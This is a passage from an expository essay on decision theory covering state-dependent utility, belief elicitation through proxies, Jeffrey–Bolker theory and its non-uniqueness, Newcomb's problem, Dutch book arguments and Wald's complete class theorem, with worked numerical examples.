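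Mononen argues in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that Baccelli's identification result is incorrect because the probabilities that go with each act are not unique. Baccelli considers only alternative probabilities and utilities that leave each state's contribution to each act's value unchanged, but an agent's ranking depends only on the totals. Suppose an act pays $100 if it rains and $50 if it stays dry. The act is worth 80 if rain has a probability of 0.6 and a dollar is always worth 1, but also if rain has a probability of 0.75 and a dollar is worth 0.9 in the rain and 1 in the dry. If we can choose new probabilities for every act, many such adjustments are possible.

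Mononen therefore requires the probabilities for all acts to come from a single collection by a fixed rule, and uses the smallest range of probabilities that fits the agent's preferences. The theorem covers both maxmin agents and agents who, like the archer, use the most favourable probabilities. It shows that these agents' preferences fix both their range of probabilities and their utilities exactly when their uncertainty is "full-dimensional". Roughly, this means that they are unsure about the relative likelihood of every pair of states that matter to them.

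Suppose, for example, that an extremely cautious buyer of health insurance treats every probability of injury from 0 to 1 as possible. She judges a policy by its worse outcome, injured or healthy, so she buys just enough cover to make the two equally good. If the policy she chooses leaves her with $70,000 when injured and $45,000 when healthy, those outcomes must have the same utility. We can therefore compare her utilities across states before we know anything about her beliefs. We could not do this with an expected-utility maximiser, whose choice of cover also depends on how likely she thinks an injury is.

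This remedy does not help with a walker who gives rain a probability of exactly 0.3, or with Mr Smith. Mononen calls expected utility a "knife-edge case", but many philosophers think a rational agent should follow it. Not every alternative helps, either. Mononen reports that Karni found the same problem in 2020 in a theory where both utilities and probabilities depend on how outcomes rank. Baccelli adds that the ranges of probabilities we infer from choices may not reflect beliefs alone. A range from 0.2 to 0.5 could come from how unsure the walker is about rain, or from how much she dislikes being unsure.

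### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas keeps expected utility and ordinary bets, but adds a second uncertainty, which he calls a proxy. His example is a woman whose husband is completely paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological condition. She gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. She is therefore indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumed that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers would conclude that she gives him a 90 per cent chance of recovery.

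Paying her for an accurate forecast would not help. The most popular method, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Under this rule, she would do best by reporting 90 per cent, because she cares much more about losing money if he recovers.

Now suppose her husband is in a clinical trial that gives half the patients a new drug and half a placebo. She knows this, but not which he received. We ask her how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. We use the scoring rule for both answers, but pay her for the first only if he recovers and for the second only if he does not. If he recovers, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo, so she has no reason to distort her first answer. The same is true of her second answer.

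She answers 80 per cent and 40 per cent. If *r* is her overall probability of recovery, the known 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug tells us that:

0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5

So *r* is 0.25, and we can fill in the rest of her beliefs.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If he received the placebo, her probability that he recovers is 0.05/0.50, or 10 per cent. Since a placebo changes nothing, her probability would be the same if there were no trial.

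Tsakas requires four things of a proxy:

- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she does not care how the proxy turned out. The drug must not have side effects that would worry her, for example.
- Some result of the proxy leaves her original belief unchanged. The placebo does this if her husband doesn't know he is in a trial, because otherwise hope alone might improve his chances.
- She accepts the stated chance of 50 per cent.
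- She thinks the proxy and the recovery are related. If she had answered 50 per cent to both questions, any value of *r* would fit. With more states, the answers for the different states must be linearly independent, so the proxy needs at least as many possible results as there are states.

Her bets can test only the last of these conditions, and only if we grant the first. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace a doubtful assumption about the variable they are studying with a more plausible one about another variable they choose. If the drug trial seems unsuitable, we could instead use a gene that half of all men carry and that is known to affect recovery. Jay Lu's 2019 method has a similar structure, but it requires many choices made after independent signals, so it can be applied to a bank's loan decisions but not to one man's illness.

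Tsakas claims we can nearly always construct a proxy. We ask several doctors for a forecast, then put a green ball in an urn for each one who predicts recovery and a red ball for each one who does not. We add some meaningless balls, half green and half red. If we draw a green ball, we tell the wife its colour and what proportion of the green balls are real forecasts. We then ask her how likely this ball is to be a real forecast if her husband recovers, and how likely if he does not. We don't need to know how reliable she thinks the doctors are, as long as she thinks their forecasts contain some information.

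If the wife knows how many doctors took part and how many meaningless balls we added, she can use the proportion to work out how many doctors predicted recovery. That would change the belief we want to measure, so we would at least have to hide the number of meaningless balls from her.

Unlike the method based on influence, a proxy can reveal beliefs about matters already settled. But it would still fail with the devastated Mr Smith. If his wife died, he would not care what we paid him, so he would have no incentive to think carefully about the question that applies in that case.

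### Leaving them undivided

The statistician Herman Rubin argued in 1987 that we can't use a rational agent's preferences to separate its utilities from its probabilities. Robert Nau argued in 2001 that for most purposes we don't need to, because the products of the two are enough to predict behaviour. For the walker, the products are 1.8 for rain and 5.6 for dry weather if she takes her umbrella, and 0 and 7.0 if she leaves it.

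The products even let us predict how she will respond to evidence. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. We double the products for rain, and the totals become 9.2 for taking the umbrella and 7.0 for leaving it, so we predict that she will take it. The prediction is the same whether we describe her original probability of rain as 0.3 or 0.6.

We can separate the two explanations by telling her that the chance of rain is 0.3, provided she believes us. If 0.3 was already her probability, she still takes the umbrella. If it was 0.6, with the matching utilities from the previous section, taking the umbrella is now worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 14 = 10.7 and leaving it is worth 0.7 × 17.5 = 12.25, so she leaves it at home. Mononen gives a practical example. If people do not wear seat belts because they think only reckless drivers have accidents, a government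 should inform them about the risks. If they know the risks but find seat belts uncomfortable, it should have the belts redesigned.

Baccelli gives a different reply, which applies even if the products predict every choice. Someone who consults an expert wants to know what the expert believes, and usually has no interest in predicting what the expert will do. Similarly, Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices. The investor wants to use the forecast in her own decision and does not care whether the expert will buy a house.

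Mrs Smith is in the same position as the investor. Nau holds that a true probability makes sense only if we take it as basic, so he would not object to her asking her husband what he thinks. But Nau also holds that our only evidence for a true probability is what the person tells us. If Mr Smith says that the operation has an even chance, his bets cannot support or refute his answer, because they fit the hopeful husband's beliefs equally well. Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical questions would give his wife a partial check, by showing whether an even chance fits both the bets he accepts and what he says money would be worth to him without her.

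## Must acts be kept apart from beliefs and outcomes?

In Savage's theory, an agent has beliefs about states and utilities for outcomes, and her acts are neither states nor outcomes. As we saw with the student deciding whether to study for an exam, this works only if the agent's acts don't affect which state occurs.

### When an act changes the chances

Suppose the student's utilities are as follows.

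| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 0 |
| Don't study | 10 | 2 |

Savage's formula uses the same probability of passing for both acts. If that probability is 0.6, studying is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and not studying is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Any other probability gives the same gap of 2, because not studying is better by 2 whether she passes or fails. But the student thinks she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and only a 0.3 chance if she doesn't. With these numbers, studying is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so she should study.

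We can make Savage's formula work by choosing different states. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that she would pass either way, a 0.6 chance that she would pass only if she studied, and a 0.1 chance that she would fail either way. Her choice does not affect which of these is true, and the formula now gives 7.2 for studying and 4.4 for not studying.

Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make the same repair for a smoker deciding whether to quit. The states have to be the ways her body might react to smoking, not how long she will live, because smoking affects how long she lives. But we must know what the agent thinks her acts influence before we can set up the states. What she thinks about this is already a belief, and Savage's method was supposed to find her beliefs from her preferences.

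If we choose the wrong states, the sure-thing principle also becomes unreasonable. Suppose passing is worth 10 to the student whether or not she studies. The two acts then have the same outcome if she passes, so the principle implies that she should ignore that column when choosing between them, even though her reason for studying would be to make passing more likely.

### Jeffrey's propositions

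Richard Jeffrey removed the need for states that are independent of acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms soon afterwards. In their theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "I study", "I pass" and "I study and pass". We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Each proposition has a probability *P* and a utility *V*, which Jeffrey calls its desirability. Acts differ from other propositions only in that the agent can make them true.

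Desirabilities obey an averaging rule. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, then:

*V*(*A* or *B*) = *V*(*A*) × *P*(*A* | *A* or *B*) + *V*(*B*) × *P*(*B* | *A* or *B*)

Here *P*(*A* | *A* or *B*) is the probability of *A*, given that one of the two is true.

Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a picnic that might take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and that Alder Park is worth 10 to you and Buckeye Park 6. You learn that the picnic will not be in Cedar Park. Alder Park is still three times as likely as Buckeye Park, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the news is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. Using the original probabilities as weights would give 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.6, which cannot be right because it is less than the value of either park.

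The rule works for the student's decision without any special choice of states. "I study" is true if she studies and passes or studies and fails. Given that she studies, these have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the desirability of studying is 7.2. We would get the same answer if we divided studying by how hard the exam is, or by what she has for breakfast, as long as we used the right desirability for each part. Savage's theory lacks this feature, as Thoma notes, so his formula valued studying at 4.8 with one set of states and 7.2 with another.

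Jeffrey's theory also needs no final outcomes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does, she might drown. How much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these are. Bolker assumes that we can always divide a proposition further in this way, so every desirability depends partly on beliefs.

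### The axioms

Bolker starts from an agent's preferences among propositions. If she has preferences about two propositions, she also has preferences about "one or the other" and about the negation of each, leaving out anything she considers impossible. Her preferences must obey four axioms:

- Ordering: they are complete and transitive.
- Continuity: roughly, if a sequence of propositions closes in on one that she ranks strictly between two others, the later members of the sequence also lie between those two.
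- Averaging: if *A* and *B* are incompatible and she prefers *A* to *B*, then "*A* or *B*" lies strictly between them. If she is indifferent between *A* and *B*, she is also indifferent between each of them and "*A* or *B*".
- Impartiality: suppose *A* and *B* are incompatible and equally good. If adding some third proposition as an alternative to each leaves them equally good, so does adding any other. (The added proposition must be incompatible with both and either better or worse than they are.)

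Impartiality plays the same role as Savage's stable-bets postulate. Suppose Alder Park and Buckeye Park are equally good and Cedar Park is worse. If Alder Park is more likely than Buckeye Park, "Alder or Cedar" is better than "Buckeye or Cedar", because it gives Cedar Park less weight. So you are indifferent between those two options only if Alder Park and Buckeye Park are equally likely. The axiom ensures that replacing Cedar Park with another park would give the same result.

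This explanation uses the averaging rule, which the axioms are supposed to justify. Broome finds that unsatisfactory, but adds that Savage's postulate has the same weakness. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

The averaging axiom is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Independence applies to mixtures of two prospects in any proportions, while in Jeffrey's theory propositions keep the probabilities they already have. Steele and Stefánsson note that averaging does not directly conflict with Allais's choices.

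The agent never has to rank the impossible acts that Savage's theory requires, because propositions keep their own probabilities. She can consider a world where a coin lands heads and the weather is fine without imagining that one causes the other. Jeffrey regarded this as the main advantage of his theory.

### The price in uniqueness

Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, there are a *P* and a *V* that satisfy the averaging rule and rank propositions as she does. But they are not unique. We can replace them with:

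*P′*(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × (*cV*(*X*) + *d*)

*V′*(*X*) = (*aV*(*X*) + *b*) / (*cV*(*X*) + *d*)

The constants must meet three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* is greater than 0, which keeps the ranking in the same order.
- *cV*(*T*) + *d* = 1, where *T* is a proposition that is true in every world. This makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- *cV*(*X*) + *d* is greater than 0 for every proposition *X* that the agent considers possible, which keeps every probability positive.

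For example, let three incompatible propositions cover all the possibilities, and let *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 1. (Bolker's theorem requires us to be able to divide each of them further, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| | *P* | *V* | *cV* + *d* | *P′* | *V′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Middling | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.25 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4 |

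The agent now thinks the bad case half as likely and minds it twice as much. It still ranks the three cases, and their combinations, in the same order. For example, "good or middling" falls from 0.67 to 0.57 but still lies between good and middling, and "good or bad" is still exactly as desirable as middling, at 0.

With *c* = −0.4, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45. The bad case is now more likely than the good one, though it began half as likely. The agent's preferences therefore do not even settle which of the two she considers more likely. However, the middling case keeps its probability of 0.25 whichever constants we choose. Any proposition exactly as desirable as *T* also keeps its probability, because that probability is always multiplied by 1.

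In Savage's theory, we could change the beliefs only by letting the utility of an outcome vary from state to state. In Jeffrey's theory, we can change them without dropping any of his assumptions. Broome reports Bolker and Jeffrey's explanation that other theories start from more preferences, including preferences among gambles that may be causally impossible. Without these gambles, we have less evidence about the agent's beliefs.

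The freedom disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. A bad enough proposition would make *cV* + *d* negative if *c* were positive, and a good enough one would if *c* were negative. So *c* must be 0 and *d* must be 1. The probabilities then stay the same, and *V* can change only by a positive affine transformation.

A bound on one side is enough to restore the freedom. If desirabilities are unbounded on only one side, we can transform them into bounded ones, so unboundedness need not mean that anything is extraordinarily good or bad. Broome also points out that we lack an intuitive description of the preferences that make desirabilities unbounded both above and below. An agent with such preferences must always be able to find something better and something worse, but this alone does not guarantee that desirabilities are unbounded.

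James Joyce and Richard Bradley make the beliefs unique in other ways. Joyce adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, since he thinks we should not expect preferences alone to fix her beliefs. Bradley instead adds preferences about conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match is off", which play part of the role that bets play in Savage's theory.

### Probability as a direction

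In *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, Abram Demski draws the transformation as a picture. The idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who built on a 2009 observation by Vladimir Nesov. Each event is an arrow from the origin. Its horizontal component is the event's probability and its vertical component is the probability multiplied by the desirability, so the arrow's slope is the desirability.

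We get the arrow for "*A* or *B*" by putting the arrows for *A* and *B* end to end, which gives the averaging rule. The agent prefers the event whose arrow is further anticlockwise. Rotating all the arrows together keeps this order but changes their horizontal and vertical lengths, and so changes the probabilities and desirabilities.

In Demski's example, a traveller must go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She thinks the two worlds are equally likely. Suppose she also thinks she is equally likely to go left or right in each world. The last two columns show what happens if we rotate the arrows by 30 degrees and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

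| | *P* | *V* | New *P* | New *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, goes left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, goes right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, goes left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, goes right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Going left was worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. They are now worth 0.97 and 0.29, so she still goes left. But on the new description, going left is evidence that she is in Right World, raising the probability of that to about 75 per cent. Her choice has become correlated with a fact she cannot affect. This makes going left look like a bad sign, but the increased value of the golden city makes up for it.

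Some readers objected that the correlation makes no sense. Demski agrees that it is odd but says it follows from the axioms. He adds that Savage's axioms exclude it only by "cheating". He concludes that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that we might think of probability as how much an agent cares about what happens in each possible world.

This conclusion is stronger than the picture supports. The rotation shows that preferences among propositions leave beliefs partly undetermined. Beliefs would be meaningless in isolation only if nothing except preferences could count as evidence about them. One reader replied that we can first justify probabilities from conditions on consistent belief, then introduce utilities. Demski later said the post's main point was instead that an agent can have an expected value for every event without a utility function that these values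 are expectations of.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues against the view that a rational agent assigns a utility to each complete physical description of the universe, and that a computer could in principle calculate this utility. People can compare events, such as a picnic and a concert, but nobody can take in a complete description of a world. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent only has to evaluate events. Complete descriptions may not even exist, because we can always add detail.

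Demski's main example is a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if she never does. No computer can calculate the utility of a world in which she never presses it, because after any finite number of days she might still press it later. But she can easily have an expectation. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Her expected utility is 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability of never pressing it rises to 2/3 and her expected utility falls to −3.3. After a second day it falls to −6. (Pressing the button at once is worth 10, so she should do that.)

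A reviewer of the post replied that expectations can be impossible to calculate too. Suppose the button is pressed on the day that a randomly chosen computer program halts, if it ever does. We can calculate the chance of a press on any particular day, but no computer can calculate the chance that the button is ever pressed. The reviewer also doubted that we need utility functions that a computer cannot calculate. Demski later said that he had combined the point about computation with two others, that we can define beliefs on events without starting from complete worlds, and that we can do the same for utilities. Those two points do not depend on the button example.

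### Newcomb's problem

Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer for the student because it uses the probability of passing given that she studies. Robert Nozick published a problem in 1969 in which using such probabilities seems to be a mistake. He credited the problem to the physicist William Newcomb.

An agent can take a closed box alone, or the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. Yesterday, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

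| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose her utility is proportional to money. By Jeffrey's rule, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she should take only the closed box. The rule gives this answer whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

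But the money is already in place. Whether the closed box contains a million or nothing, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The student could make a similar argument for not studying, since that was better in each column, but her argument fails because studying helps her pass. Leaving the open box doesn't affect what is in the closed one, although it is excellent evidence that the closed one is full.

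Causal decision theorists therefore replace the probability of a world given the act with the probability that the world would come about if the agent performed the act. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes the two formulas side by side, with a sum over possible worlds *w*:

Desirability(*A*) = Σ *V*(*w*) × *P*(*w* | *A*)

Choiceworthiness(*A*) = Σ *V*(*w*) × *P*(*w* // *A*)

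The two formulas use the same values but different probabilities. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the closed box contains the million. Her choice cannot change what is in the box, so we use *q* for both acts. Taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so she should take both. The two formulas agree for the student if studying and passing are correlated only because studying helps.

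Less artificial cases have the same structure. Broome describes a government deciding whether to expand the money supply. If the public does not expect an expansion, expanding raises employment and not expanding changes nothing. If the public does expect one, expanding only causes inflation and not expanding causes a depression. Expanding is therefore better whatever the public expects. But the public usually guesses right, so by Jeffrey's rule the government should not expand.

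Broome thinks this counts against Jeffrey's theory as an account of what to choose, but not as an account of what is good. He imagines two self-interested twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one acts nastily, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. If each twin is 90 per cent likely to do what the other does, the desirability of acting nicely is 4.5 and that of acting nastily is 1.6. A twin who learned that she was going to act nicely would have reason to be pleased, because her sister would probably do the same. But if she can choose, Broome thinks she should act nastily, because she gets more that way whatever her sister does. Defenders of Jeffrey's rule deny that the better act and the act she should choose can differ.

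Causal decision theorists can also use Jeffrey's propositions, but they had difficulty finding axioms that would support their theory as Bolker's support Jeffrey's. Allan Gibbard used Savage's theorem, and so needed constant acts. Brad Armendt used a theorem by Peter Fishburn, which requires acts that could make up for anything, even the destruction of all life on earth by an asteroid. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, extends Bolker's theorem instead. He starts from two rankings of propositions under various suppositions, one by likelihood and one by desirability. Together, the two rankings fit only one probability function, and they fix her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

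The same theorem supports both Jeffrey's rule and causal decision theory. We get Jeffrey's rule if we read "suppose I take both boxes" as "suppose it turns out that I take both", and causal decision theory if we read it as "suppose I were to take both". Joyce therefore thinks the two sides agree about what makes an outcome valuable but disagree about which beliefs should guide a choice. So acts can be propositions like any others, but on the causal view the agent also needs beliefs about what her acts would cause, which her ordinary conditional probabilities do not supply.

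### Can you predict your own choice?

If acts are propositions, an agent has a probability for each of them, including the act she is deciding whether to perform. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats this as an advantage over Savage's theory. It argues that an agent is part of the world and can have thoughts such as "I will pick up the pen", so a complete account of her beliefs should include them. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent cannot have such probabilities while she is deciding, or at least that decision theory should not use them. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Joyce disagrees, as does Alan Hájek in his reply, *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*.

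One argument against these probabilities is that they don't affect the decision. Studying is worth 7.2 and not studying 4.4 whether the student thinks she has a 20 or a 90 per cent chance of studying. Demski likewise observes that his traveller's decision would be the same whatever the probabilities of going left and right.

This is true of Jeffrey's rule, but not always of causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's probability that the closed box is full depends on what she expects to do. If she is 90 per cent sure she will take only the closed box, *q* is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. Taking both boxes is still better by $1,000, but in other problems the choice can change. Suppose a traveller believes that Death has predicted, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether she will visit Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting for her there. If she is 90 per cent sure she will go to Damascus,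 she thinks there is an 89.2 per cent chance that Death is there, so Aleppo seems safer. If she then becomes 90 per cent sure she will go to Aleppo, Damascus seems safer.

Levi and Spohn might take this instability as a reason to ban such beliefs. But a ban is hard to combine with the rest of causal decision theory. If the agent in Newcomb's problem assigns a value to *q* and trusts the predictor's record, her probability of taking only the closed box must be (*q* − 0.01)/0.98. She would have to give up *q* to avoid that probability, and the causal formula requires *q*.

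A second argument concerns bets. A bet that pays the student $100 if she studies may lead her to study for the money, just as the archer might miss on purpose. Her willingness to bet then reflects what she wants rather than what she expects. Spohn and Levi took this as a reason to deny that she has any probability for studying. Joyce and Hájek reject that inference, and Mr Smith's case suggests they are right. His bets were a poor guide to whether he thought the operation would succeed, but he still had an opinion about it. The student can also predict what her friends will do and what she will do next week. It would be strange if she lost this ability as soon as she began to deliberate.

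Someone who is deliberating may, however, have unusual freedom in what to believe. Joyce holds that she need not base her prediction of what she will do on her past behaviour, because her decision can make the prediction true. A student who has never studied before can become confident that she will study tonight just by deciding to.

Another difficulty is that she can seem to stop wanting to study merely because she has decided to. Suppose she first thought she was equally likely to study or not, so that *T*, which is true whatever she does, had a desirability of 5.8. Studying, at 7.2, was better than *T* by 1.4. Once she is sure she will study, *T* is also worth 7.2. Schwarz attributes the apparent loss of desire to where we put the zero. If we always set *T* to 0, the zero moves up when she becomes certain and the value of studying falls from 1.4 to 0, but if we keep the values of the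 possible worlds fixed, studying is worth 7.2 both before and after.

Changing the scale does not help with the acts she has ruled out. They now have a probability of 0, so the averaging rule would require dividing by 0. Jeffrey gave them all the same desirability by convention. But a student who is certain she will study can still think going to a party would be better than going to bed, and may need that comparison to explain her decision. Joyce solves this by taking conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by division. The student can then have a probability of enjoying the party, given that she goes, even though she is certain she won't go.

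## What do the arguments for probabilistic belief assume about utility?

So far, we have described beliefs with a probability function. Such a function gives no proposition a value below 0, gives 1 to any proposition that must be true, and gives "*A* or *B*" the sum of the values of *A* and *B* when they cannot both be true. Someone who is 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of dry weather breaks these rules, because her beliefs add up to 1.2. Savage's theorem excludes such beliefs, but only for agents that accept his postulates about preference. Other arguments try to show more directly what is wrong with such beliefs. In Dutch book arguments, the fault is a guaranteed loss of money. In Wald's complete class theorem, it is choosing acts that are worse than some alternative in every state, and in accuracy arguments, it is having beliefs that are further from the truth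 than they need to be.

### Dutch books

Suppose the walker will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

The betting quotient is the price of a bet divided by its prize, here 0.6. De Finetti's theorem, now usually called the Dutch book theorem, states that if an agent will buy or sell bets at quotients that break the rules of probability, someone can choose a set of those bets on which she is certain to lose. If the walker's quotients were 0.4 and 0.4, a bookmaker would buy both bets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. If instead her quotients were 0.3 for rain, 0.1 for snow and 0.3 for "rain or snow", on a day when it could not do both, the bookmaker would sell her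 the two separate bets for 40 cents and buy the combined bet from her for 30 cents. The payouts would cancel, and she would lose 10 cents.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports. If the betting quotients obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. This is because each bet has an expected value of zero, so any combination of them does too, whereas a combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value.

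Both theorems are about prices. The argument reaches a conclusion about beliefs by assuming that someone who believes a proposition to degree *q* should regard *q* dollars as a fair price for a $1 bet on it. Brad Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) describes an idealised setting in which an agent announces her betting quotients and commits to betting at them for stakes of any size. Her opponent knows her quotients but knows nothing about the world that she doesn't. Any certain loss must therefore come from the quotients themselves, but whether they match her degrees of belief depends on her utilities.

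One assumption of the betting argument is that the bettor's utility is proportional to money. Suppose a woman with $100 thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and her utility is the square root of her total wealth. She will pay at most $43.75 for a bet that wins $100 if it rains, and will not sell that bet for less than $56.25. She has the same two prices for a bet on dry weather. A bookmaker who mistook her buying prices for fair prices would conclude that her probabilities for rain and dry weather add up to only 0.875. With a prize of $1, her two prices are 49.94 and 50.06 cents, so the problem almost disappears. De Finetti recommended limiting the stakes, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

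Dutch book arguments also assume that money is worth the same to the bettor in every state. Baccelli notes that state-dependent utility complicates these arguments. For example, the downhearted husband thinks his wife's operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but his betting quotients are 2/3 for success and 1/3 for failure because money is worth more to him if it succeeds. These quotients obey the rules of probability, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him, even though they don't match his beliefs.

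Someone whose beliefs break the rules can also have betting quotients that obey them. We assumed that a walker with beliefs of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather would pay 60 cents for each bet. If she instead evaluates each bet state by state, as in Savage's formula, her fair price for either is 50 cents, which protects her from a sure loss. At that price, the bet on rain gains her 50 cents if it rains and loses her 50 cents if it stays dry, and 0.6 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 = 0. Brian Hedden observed in 2013 that the usual link between beliefs and fair prices assumes that beliefs in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, which is a large part of what the argument is meant to prove.

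Finally, the arguments assume that bets that are acceptable separately remain acceptable together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a passenger with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. She might accept either of two $2 bets for the chance of winning enough to buy a newspaper, but refuse to make both because she would have to walk home if she lost them. Jacob, the bettor with Buchak's preferences, is another exception, because his buying and selling prices for the same bet are far apart although his beliefs obey the rules.

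### Replies to these problems

One reply is to pay the bets in utility instead of money. Paying in tickets for a raffle with a single prize comes close to this. An agent who obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms values 20 tickets exactly twice as much as 10, because they double her chance of winning. This handles the case of the woman who dislikes risk, but it assumes the independence axiom, which Jacob's preferences violate. It also assumes that the prize is worth the same to the agent in every state.

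Another objection is that the walker may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. Her quotients could even make her money. If someone bought both bets from her for 60 cents each, she would receive $1.20 and pay out $1. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and points out that it seems to support breaking the rules of probability just as strongly as a Dutch book supports obeying them. He answers that agents should accept bets that are better than fair, as well as fair ones. A walker whose quotients are 0.5 and 0.5 will then also sell both bets at 60 cents, so she gets the certain gain without being open to the certain loss.

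Many philosophers now think the loss only illustrates an inconsistency. Ramsey wrote that such a person's "choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The walker who priced rain, snow and "rain or snow" values the same prospect at 40 cents as two bets and 30 cents as one, which Armendt calls a divided mind. On this reading, she is inconsistent whether or not she ever meets a bookmaker. But the argument still has to assume that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, because the passenger who needs her bus fare can price a pair of bets differently without being inconsistent. The reading also fits some violations badly. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be only 90 per cent sure of it. If the rules require certainty about every mathematical truth, she breaks them, although she hasn't valued anything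 in two ways.

In 2004, David Christensen tried to isolate beliefs by considering "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that beliefs that break the rules of probability are defective in a simple agent, because they make bets that are certain to lose seem fair, and that the same beliefs are therefore defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the defect may lie in the combination of those beliefs with a simple agent's preferences. This objection seems right, because the argument assumes a convenient form of utility and then draws a conclusion about people whose utility is different.

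### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald found a way to derive beliefs without asking for prices. He took the utilities as given and ruled out an act only if some other act does better in every state.

Suppose a stallholder must decide what to stock before she knows the weather.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas only | 10 | 0 |
| Sun hats only | 0 | 10 |
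| Some of each | 4 | 4 |

Neither umbrellas nor sun hats beat the mixed stock in both kinds of weather. But she could toss a fair coin to choose between them, which has an expected utility of 5 whether it rains or stays dry. The mixed stock has a utility of only 4 in either case, so the coin toss dominates it. No probability of rain makes the mixed stock the best choice either. If her probability of rain is *p*, umbrellas have an expected utility of 10*p* and sun hats 10(1 − *p*), and at least one of these is always 5 or more.

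Now suppose the mixed stock is worth 6 in either weather. No coin toss, fair or biased, beats it in both states. It is also the best choice for any probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, because neither 10*p* nor 10(1 − *p*) is then above 6.

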